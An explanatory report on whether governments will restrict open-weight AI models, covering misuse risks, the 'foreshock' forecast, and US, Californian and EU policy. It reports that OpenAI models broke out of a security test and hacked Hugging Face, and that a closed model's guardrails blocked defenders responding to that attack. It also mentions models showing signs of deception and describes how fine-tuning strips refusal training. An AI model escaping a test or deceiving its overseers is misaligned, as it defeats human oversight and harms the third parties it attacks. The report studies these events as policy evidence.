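# Will governments restrict open-weight AI models once they prove dangerous?

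## Open-weight models and the expectation that governments will step in

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, examine it and alter it by further training (fine-tuning) without asking the developer. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China have all released open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and people can use the model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are closed.

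People often call open-weight models "open source", but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reserves that term for releases that include the code and training data as well as the weights. Most models described as "open" come with only the weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that outsiders cannot rebuild such a model from scratch but can run and repurpose it, which is what matters when assessing its danger.

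Most open-weight models cause little concern, and the argument over restrictions is about the few that come near the frontier, the level of the most capable models at a given time. In 2025 Hugging Face, the main site where developers post open-weight models, held more than 200,000 that generate text. Even among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times the size of others.

### What a developer gives up on release

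A company with a closed model defends against misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering users' requests and the model's answers, and closing the accounts of people who abuse it. When someone finds a way around these defences, engineers patch the version that everybody uses.

Publishing the weights permanently removes most of this. Nageswaran writes in *Open weight AI has already diffused across the world* that nobody can call back a file that sits on 10,000 computers. The developer can take down the download page or publish a corrected version, but people who have the old one can keep using it. Monitoring ends too. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum essay from February 2026, gives the example of the filters Anthropic uses to block answers about biological weapons. Such a filter is a separate layer around the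 model, so a person who runs an open model on their own machine can leave it out, and the developer never learns what that person asked.

Refusal training is part of a model's weights, so users download it with the model, but further training can undo it cheaply. Hugging Face hosts thousands of variants whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning people accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that resist tampering, or to erase hazardous knowledge from a model before release. Critics say these methods either damage useful abilities or can be circumvented. Licence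 terms have not solved the problem either. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

Hardware still limits who can use the largest models. Most people cannot run Moonshot's Kimi K3 on their own computer, although Nageswaran writes that anyone can. The model, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that the most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. Unlike a state, an amateur would have to rent such a model from a hosting provider, a company that runs models on its own servers for others.

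### What openness is good for

Access to the weights lets researchers outside the big companies examine and stress-test a model directly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, emphasised this in an open letter of 24 July 2026 with some two dozen co-signatories. According to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*, they argued that a broad community can find weaknesses and develop safeguards, while closed models may fail in ways no outsider can detect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with much of the letter but disputed this argument. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that he thinks open weights do not make safeguards easier to develop and wide access does not necessarily favour defenders. He worries most about biology, where an attacker might work quickly and defence would take years.

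The defenders' side has at least one good case. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff tried to use a commercial closed model to help them respond, but its guardrails blocked them, so they used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The incident supports the defenders' side on software security, but it is very little evidence about pathogens.

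Any firm with servers can offer a published model, so hosting providers compete, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes how this pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Open-weight models also help protect privacy, since a hospital that runs one in its own data centre need not send patient records to another company. They appeal to countries because they offer independence. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* warns that reliance on a single supplier would let one foreign government switch off a nation's AI overnight.

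Nobody has measured well how large these benefits are. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open-weight models and had to reason from research on open-source software in general. A Hindustan Times editorial observes that many of the loudest supporters also have money at stake, since Nvidia sells more chips when there are many small builders and Meta's free models undercut its rivals. It adds that Anthropic's preferred remedies favour companies that already own the computing power.

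### The expectation, its holders and its doubters

Since nobody can undo a release and models keep improving, many people expect that once an open-weight model shows a serious dangerous capability, governments will force developers to stop releasing models with comparable abilities. "Serious" here means something like substantial help with a biological weapon or with attacks on critical computer systems. Weaker open models would not be affected. A person can accept this forecast while thinking the result would be a disaster.

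Scott Alexander gives the clearest version in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). Citing the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the Hugging Face hack, he argues that the public hates making sacrifices to prevent a disaster but loves reacting to one. He predicts that criminals will use open-weight models to hack, causing billions of dollars in damage, and then "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He expects biology to follow the same course. An AI that doubles the effect of an attack will come before one that multiplies it by a thousand, and he thinks two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax mailing would be enough to set off a ban. His advice to people who worry about AI depends on this forecast being right. He says they should not spend political capital on a pre-emptive ban, because they would lose and because the first "foreshock" will bring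 about a ban without their help.

He had said something similar in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, about a widely read scenario he helped write. He predicted that once AI masters cyberwarfare, governments will restrict open models unless developers can guarantee that nobody can train them to hack, and that companies such as Meta and DeepSeek will come under pressure to hold releases back. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that states have absorbed every technology that threatened their monopoly on violence, from tanks to supercomputers, and he expects them to take control of frontier AI too. He sees American officials' interest in restricting open models as one early sign of this.

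Holden Karnofsky made a related proposal in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), that companies and regulators agree in advance on rules of the form "if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". His example of X is the ability to coach a malicious person with no relevant expertise to a better than one-in-ten chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person would have a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months. He saw a case for a rule that no developer may release a model with this capability openly, though he left open whether the benefits of openness would outweigh it. He thought such regulation might be possible in "two or so years", which would have been the autumn of 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others also recommended if-then commitments in the journal *Science*. All this is weak support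 for the forecast that governments will step in, because people draft commitments in advance when they do not trust the reaction to come by itself.

Webster writes that since DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025, observers have speculated that Beijing would force Chinese companies to close their models. The companies kept releasing open models anyway. He infers that Chinese officials did not consider the risk of the strongest ones, including Kimi K3, unacceptable, though he thinks they have not yet settled how to balance openness and control.

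Two forum posts give reasons to doubt the forecast. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027"* complains that scenario writers gradually stop mentioning open models without explaining who would regulate them, or how anyone would do it quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, replied there that a minor lab might publish a very strong model in 2028, but that this was "not at all guaranteed", given "the obvious risks of doing so". His reply doesn't clarify how open models would be regulated. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that people in 2020 would have listed signs of deception in AI models as a trigger for pausing, and that models have since shown such signs but nobody paused.

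Others doubt that governments should act at all. That is a separate question from whether they will, but this opposition makes restrictions politically harder to impose. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* treats restriction as the greater danger, to both innovation and liberty. There is also little lobbying for restrictions. Alexander looked for organisations leading a campaign against open weights and found none that admitted to it. Anthropic is often suspected of leading one, but in *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denies that the company ever advocated a ban and calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

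### Six conditions

The forecast sounds like one event. It needs at least six things to go right.

1. Someone detects the danger, and officials believe it. Karnofsky describes how tests err in both directions: a model may reveal an ability only after better prompting or more training, or may seem to have one because it memorised similar problems. Özcan and colleagues fear that governments will learn that a model crossed a threshold only after its release.

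2. Officials attribute the danger to openness. They will want to know the marginal risk, meaning what an open release adds to what people can already do with closed models, the internet and other tools. The Hugging Face hack was a poor advertisement for restricting open weights, since closed models did the damage and an open one helped the victim.

3. A government has the legal authority to act. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means". Elsewhere a ministry may first need a new law.

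4. That government accepts the cost. It would give up some of the benefits above, and it might hand an advantage to a rival. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* reproduces an interview in which the US vice-president, JD Vance, considers a pause in AI development. He does not know whether the country could take one, he answers, because China might not.

5. The rule reaches the developer. National law binds companies with offices, staff or customers in the country, and a foreign lab may have none of these. Karnofsky concedes that patchy enforcement could hold back careful developers while careless ones rush ahead.

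6. The government acts in time. Because nobody can recall the weights, this means before the dangerous release. The warning period is roughly the lag between closed and open models, which Alexander puts at about six months; Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

Alexander's own version has trouble meeting the sixth condition, because a ban that follows the first attack leaves the model used in that attack in circulation. He accepts this because he expects the early models to be only modestly dangerous. But he acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the arrival of slightly dangerous models and catastrophic ones, in which case there would be no foreshock.

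Some arithmetic helps here, with invented numbers. Suppose that each condition has a probability of 0.8 and that the six are independent. Then the chance that all of them hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

Six likely steps make an unlikely whole. For even odds, each step would need a probability of about 0.89.

But the conditions are not independent, which can change the answer a great deal. For example, a shocking, well-publicised attack might have a 50% chance of happening, with each condition holding with probability 0.95 if it does and 0.65 if it does not. The average for each condition is still 0.8, but the chance of all six is now 0.5 × 0.95⁶ + 0.5 × 0.65⁶, or about 0.41. If the conditions always held or failed together, it would be 0.8. The foreshock argument is that the conditions are correlated, because one disaster would make officials believe in the danger,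 blame open weights, pass a law and accept its downsides. A disaster would do much less for the fifth condition, since an attack in one country gives that country no jurisdiction over a lab in another.

The steps can also be negatively correlated. A stronger open model makes the danger more credible, but it also gives a government more to lose by giving the model up. Negative correlation brings the total below 0.26, and in the extreme case to zero.

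None of this is an estimate of the real probability. Any event can look improbable if it is divided into enough required steps, and a government may find a way to act even if one is missing. For example, an official with no statute to invoke can still call the company.

### Four outcomes that look alike

The reason a strong model's weights aren't released makes no difference to the result for users, but it is crucial to forecasting whether governments will restrict open-weight models.

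A legal ban forbids developers from publishing open-weight models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in his book *The Coming Wave* for banning powerful open models, according to Nageswaran. In July 2026, US officials reportedly considered a narrower ban, which would have stopped American companies from using Chinese open-weight models but would not have prevented any release. Amodei objected in a post that criminals are rarely legitimate American businesses, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models*.

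Under a licence or testing duty, a developer may publish a model once an authority agrees or the model passes an evaluation. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, by Shepard and Eastland, reports that Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and that Senator Mark Warner has called for mandatory testing of the most advanced ones. The Manhattan Institute would use evaluations to increase openness, with American labs publishing capable models on a regular schedule once these passed, in exchange for relief from antitrust law. How restrictive a testing duty is depends on the test. If evaluators assume, as they reasonably might, that users will remove the safeguards, a developer cannot get a hazardous model through by training it to refuse, and the duty in effect bans that model.

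Informal government pressure leaves no text to read or challenge in court. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to their most advanced models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) relays a report that the Ministry of Commerce was leading the talks. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* cautioned that there was no published regulation and no decision at that point. If such pressure leads a company to hold back weights it would otherwise have released, it fulfils the forecast in a weak sense.

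A developer's own decision to withhold a model does not fulfil the expectation that governments will step in. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, in which its staff trained the model towards malicious tasks. They concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released it. Other developers withhold models for commercial reasons. In April, the Taipei Times (2026) described Alibaba's retreat from openness as a way to charge for its best models and escape a price war, and noted that ByteDance had always kept its models closed. Alibaba had begun to close its models for commercial reasons before the Chinese government started talks with the two companies, which Gradient Flow dates from June.

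## 2023 to 2025: governments wait for evidence, then promote open models

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI asked for a study of open-weight models but did not restrict them. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. According to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), section 4.6 of the order told the Secretary of Commerce to consult companies, academics and civil society about "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and then send the president recommendations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. The order counted one as dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to security, for example by making it much easier for a non-expert to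 produce a biological weapon.

People had been arguing about open-weight models for months. The weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, and in June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to the company to complain about its lack of precautions. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

### The dispute behind the order

A month before the order, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the risks of publishing the weights of some future models could outweigh the benefits. They thought most models could stay open, but that developers would probably soon build models capable enough for misuse to do extreme harm.

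Defenders of openness often cite open-source software, which tends to be safer because anyone who finds a flaw can write a patch and users will install it. Seger and colleagues doubted that this carries over to AI, because engineers cannot reliably patch a dangerous ability out of a model, let alone out of copies already downloaded. They also argued that developers can get much of the benefit of openness in other ways, such as releasing a model in stages or giving outside researchers special access. They wanted governments to oversee open releases and to enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough.

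In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that showing an open model can write a convincing phishing email proves little if criminals already write them. They proposed that analysts measure marginal risk, the risk open models add to what already exists, and set out six steps for doing so. One of their examples was using open models to find security flaws in software.

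The analyst first specifies who would attack, whom, and how. In this example, attackers would use a model to search code for flaws they can exploit. The second step is to ask how large this risk is without open models, since attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws. The third is to examine existing defences. Defenders use the same tools, and many companies pay outsiders who report a flaw. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with both the older tools and closed models. The fifth step is to ask how hard it would be to defend against any added risk, given that defenders can use the new models too. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether defenders will keep pace.

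Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to grade earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, disinformation, voice-cloning scams and biological weapons. Most had skipped steps. Some of the biology studies, for example, had not compared people who used a model with people who had only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research at the time was not enough to characterise the marginal risk. Fake sexual images of real people were an exception, because open image models had plainly made these easier to produce and the defences were poor.

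The two papers are compatible, because Kapoor and colleagues assessed the evidence about models that existed in early 2024, while Seger and colleagues were writing about stronger ones to come. The disagreement is over what to do in the meantime. Under the framework, a lack of demonstrated marginal risk does not show that the marginal risk is small, though it is easy to confuse the two.

The 2024 findings about what models could do are now out of date, especially the one about software flaws, given the Hugging Face hack. But closed models carried out that hack, which complicates the framework. If criminals can get the same help from a closed model, an open one adds less risk. The marginal risk of open weights is therefore larger when the safeguards on closed models work well.

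### NTIA's three options

NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report on 30 July. The report judged open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and smaller models. New America's Open Technology Institute praised this choice in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024).

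The agency weighed three policies, the first of which was to restrict publication. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* lists several forms of restriction, including a prohibition, export controls, licences and a staged release in which access widens as the developer checks for harm. Restriction might make it harder to misuse models trained on biological data, and it might deny rival countries a base to build on. But it would hamper safety research, could push investment and talent abroad, and would leave the risk in place if other countries kept publishing. It might also miss existing harms, since people were already making sexual images of children with models well below the order's size threshold.

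The commenters disagreed widely. Databricks, a software company, told NTIA that the biggest risks it saw would come from a prohibition. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that nobody had yet tested how much a model purposely trained on virology literature would help someone develop a biological weapon, so evidence was lacking partly because the experiments hadn't been done. Several commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as speech, as some courts have held for source code. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein had argued that no such general right exists.

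The opposite policy was to leave the matter to developers, or go further and promote openness through subsidies and government purchasing. This would burden companies least, but NTIA thought it would limit the government's ability to understand the risks as they evolved.

NTIA chose the third policy, which was to monitor the models and prepare to act. It recommended that the government not restrict widely available weights "at this time". It found that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor showed that they would never be appropriate. The agency added that a ban would cut off much of the evidence officials needed.

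### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA's *Recommendations* describes a three-step cycle that would begin with the government collecting evidence, requiring developers to undergo audits if necessary. The government would pay special attention to closed models that were ahead of the best open ones, because their capabilities are a good guide to what open models will be able to do later. For every risk, officials would keep a set of indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses.

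Officials would then evaluate the evidence, mainly the lag between closed and open models, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway". NTIA wrote that restrictions work best before a capability reaches an open model. It also warned against judging models by size alone. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks, though only the larger model met the executive order's definition.

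If the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, the government would act. It could keep a model from the public entirely, allow access only through a hosted service, or order platforms not to carry the restricted weights. It could instead leave the weights alone and control the physical materials an attacker needs. NTIA thought that existing export law might authorize restrictions on weights, but did not examine the question in detail.

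The plan depends on closed models reaching dangerous capabilities before open ones do. NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arise only after someone had built or released a model with the capability. Officials would have time to respond if that model were closed, because open models would still have to catch up, but they would have none if its weights were already public.

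### No trigger, and little monitoring

The nearest thing to a trigger is a grid in NTIA's *Appendix* for a model that helps someone make a weapon. The grid uses two indicators: how much training a person needs before the model is enough help, and how hard the materials are to buy. The table below lists the grid's responses. "Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models of a certain class, "materials" means restricting particular supplies, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on how customers may retrain closed models.

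| Where the materials come from | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctoral degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
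| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

In NTIA's worked example, a model lets someone with a specialised master's degree make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions. NTIA says the government should then "consider" restricting either the models or the materials. Restricting models is the only response in two of the table's sixteen cells, where the law already controls the materials tightly and the person has at most a bachelor's degree. In nine other cells, officials could restrict models or choose another response.

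NTIA wrote that the grid only illustrates how a decision might work. The agency left the actual thresholds for triggering restrictions to subject-matter experts and told the government to develop them.

NTIA admitted in its 2024 report that the United States lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks of open models or respond to them effectively. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, less than six months after the report came out, and no agency is known to have published a set of risk indicators with thresholds since. Some of the testing went ahead. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. It found the Chinese models less capable and much easier to manipulate into obeying malicious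 instructions. The assessment was useful, but it covered a rival's products and set no threshold for government action.

### California's SB 1047

While NTIA was reading its comments, California's legislature was working on a bill that could have blocked a release. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, it applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test the model, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred developers from making a model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such a harm.

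The bill treated open and closed models alike, and open developers said they could not comply as a result. Early versions required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which is impossible once other people have copies. Amendments limited this duty to models that the developer controls. Developers also feared liability for what others made from their models. In response, the legislature shifted responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million doing so.

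SB 1047 left the original developer responsible for cheaper modifications, including the removal of safeguards. If a model had a dangerous ability that refusal training only suppressed, its developer would have found it hard to argue that publishing the weights was reasonable care. For such a model, the bill would probably have worked as a ban on publishing the weights, although it neither required a licence nor mentioned a ban.

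The bill also included a version of marginal risk. A harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than models the bill covered. A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous release by pointing to another large model that was just as dangerous.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost. He thought this might give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models did equal damage. He also thought the bill should have considered whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting. He did not give openness as a reason for the veto. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

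The veto is weak evidence about what governments do when a model proves dangerous, because no model had yet done so. The bill would not have covered any open-weight model of the time. The largest, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under half the bill's threshold.

### An export rule for closed weights only

The Biden administration restricted the export of certain closed models' weights a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which runs American export controls, included the restriction in a rule issued on 13 January 2025 that mostly concerned advanced chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* says it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* called these the first export controls on AI model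 weights.

The bureau's reasons for the rule would have applied equally to open models. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in FR Tracker's copy, cites assessments by American intelligence and homeland security officials that advanced AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. Yet the rule "does not in any way inhibit the publication of model weights", according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A company would have needed permission to send its most advanced weights to a firm in an untrusted country, but it could have posted them online for anyone, including that firm, to download without permission.

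The exemption was consistent with American export law, which has long left published technology outside its scope, and no company had yet published weights that crossed the threshold. But it would also have loosened the control on closed models over time. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule did not control any model that took fewer operations to train than the most advanced published one. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, closed models trained with fewer would also have been exempt.

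Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but on 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security told enforcement officials not to enforce it and promised a formal repeal and a replacement (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The Commerce Department objected that the rule imposed burdensome requirements and insulted dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. It did not discuss whether model weights were dangerous.

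### DeepSeek and the Hawley bill

On the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem at length before answering. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) rated it on a par with OpenAI's o1, a closed model that first appeared on 12 September 2024. In NTIA's terms, the runway for this capability was about four months. Both models are now far behind the frontier, but four months is still very little time for a government to write a regulation.

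R1 also shows how little a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have caught. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model underneath R1, which gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold in SB 1047 and the export rule. The further training that turned V3 into R1 added far too little compute to reach the threshold.

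The first bill in response came nine days later from Senator Hawley, one of the two senators who had written to Meta in 2023. His office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, mentions DeepSeek's "data-harvesting" and the fall in American technology stocks. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would have made it illegal, after 180 days, to import AI technology from China or export it there. TechInformed (2025) interpreted this as covering downloads of R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies.

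These prohibitions did not depend on what a model could do. They would have made a harmless Chinese model illegal but let an American company sell a dangerous one at home. The export clause would also have restricted American open releases. Gupta and Reddie point out that if a researcher posted an AI codebase publicly and a Chinese university downloaded it, this would count as an export. They add that the definition of AI was broad enough to include practically all software, and that widely used American tools such as PyTorch contain code from Chinese contributors. The government had few officials to enforce the prohibitions.

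Gupta and Reddie expected that Congress would not pass the bill without heavy changes, and Congress has not passed it at all. In June 2026 the bill tracker WTFVote still listed the latest action as referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced the bill.

### The government takes a side

By mid-2025 the Trump administration was drafting a national AI strategy. Özcan and colleagues reported that many observers expected it to favour openness. But they also saw a possible compromise, in which the government would encourage open releases up to some level of capability and protect the most advanced models as national security assets.

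*Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published on 23 July 2025, set no such ceiling. It described open models as valuable to start-ups, researchers, and businesses that cannot send sensitive data to a closed model's developer. It also described them as strategically valuable, because models adopted around the world could become global standards, and the administration wanted those to be American. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models and said the federal government should create a "supportive environment" for open ones. It assigned NTIA, which a year earlier had proposed monitoring open models for danger, to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use them.

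The plan also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it did not connect the results to any restriction on publishing weights. When the White House finalised a voluntary review framework for AI models in 2026, it apparently left out open-weight ones too, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

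DeepSeek's release of R1 had changed the argument. In 2023 the main concern about open models was that adversaries might misuse them, so restricting them at home seemed protective. After R1, China was publishing good models of its own, and every American model that stayed closed left it more of the market. NTIA had listed this loss of market share as one consideration among many in 2024, but a year later it was the basis of the policy.

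### OpenAI tests its own release

Thirteen days after the Action Plan, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had delayed the release for a safety test that no government required. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which was meant to estimate how dangerous the model could become in biology and cybersecurity if a skilled adversary trained it for harm.

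They compared this worst-case version with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models already available from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The worst-case gpt-oss was weaker in both fields than o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which its internal rules require stronger safeguards. It did slightly better than the other open-weight models on some biology tests, but on most of them at least one existing model came close. OpenAI based its decision to go ahead with the release on these results.

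It was a better test than most developers run, because it assumed someone would remove the safeguards. But its second comparison, like any measure of marginal risk whose baseline includes earlier open releases, can miss a gradual increase in danger. Suppose each new open model is 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one before it. No single release looks significant, but after twenty the danger has grown by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. The export rule's rising threshold had the same problem. A fixed standard such as OpenAI's "High" avoids it, but OpenAI sets that standard itself and may change it.

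Other developers did not hold themselves to this standard. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially dangerous in chemistry, biology and related fields, while DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks and was released with minimal constraints. They acknowledge that general benchmarks do not measure the abilities that worried Anthropic. The comparison still suggests that one company's caution did little to delay the release of comparable models with fewer safeguards.

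OpenAI's result applies to the open models of August 2025. Much stronger ones, including GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, have since replaced them, so the gpt-oss test is not evidence that the newer models are safe.

### California returns with SB 53

One year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped the rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can fine these developers up to $1 million per violation, including for failure to follow their own frameworks.

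California's law does not exempt open-weight models, because it counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment. But a developer who honestly reports a serious risk may still publish the weights if its own framework permits the release. The law gives California information it did not have before, which accomplishes part of the information collection NTIA had recommended, but it does not empower the state to stop a release. It also would not cover a model trained with as little computation as R1. Even the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would not automatically cover such a model.

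## The European Union: binding duties, with an exemption that ends at systemic risk

European law includes the power to stop a release, which California's legislature dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Act exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, unless the model is among the most capable.

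### How the exemption came about

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act included no specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some after ChatGPT appeared, and its position of June 2023 applied them to open-source models as well. That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, open or closed, and suggested codes of conduct instead. France and Germany had domestic developers to consider, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The negotiators reached a compromise in December. Developers of all general-purpose models would have light duties, with some relief for open-source models, and developers of a small class of systemic-risk models would have heavier duties whether or not they published the weights.

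The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the Act. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters takes roughly that many operations, so the category is wide.

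### What Article 53 lifts and what it leaves

Article 53 gives the developer of a general-purpose model four main duties. The developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the first two duties do not apply to free and open-source models, and under the guidelines, neither does the duty to appoint a representative.

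| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
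| Cooperation with the authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The Act gives two reasons for this exemption. Open models help research and the European economy, and a developer who publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use is already quite transparent. The copyright duties still apply because weights reveal little about the training data.

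To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require large companies to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licences require this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so on the Commission's reading they are not open source. A developer may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups.

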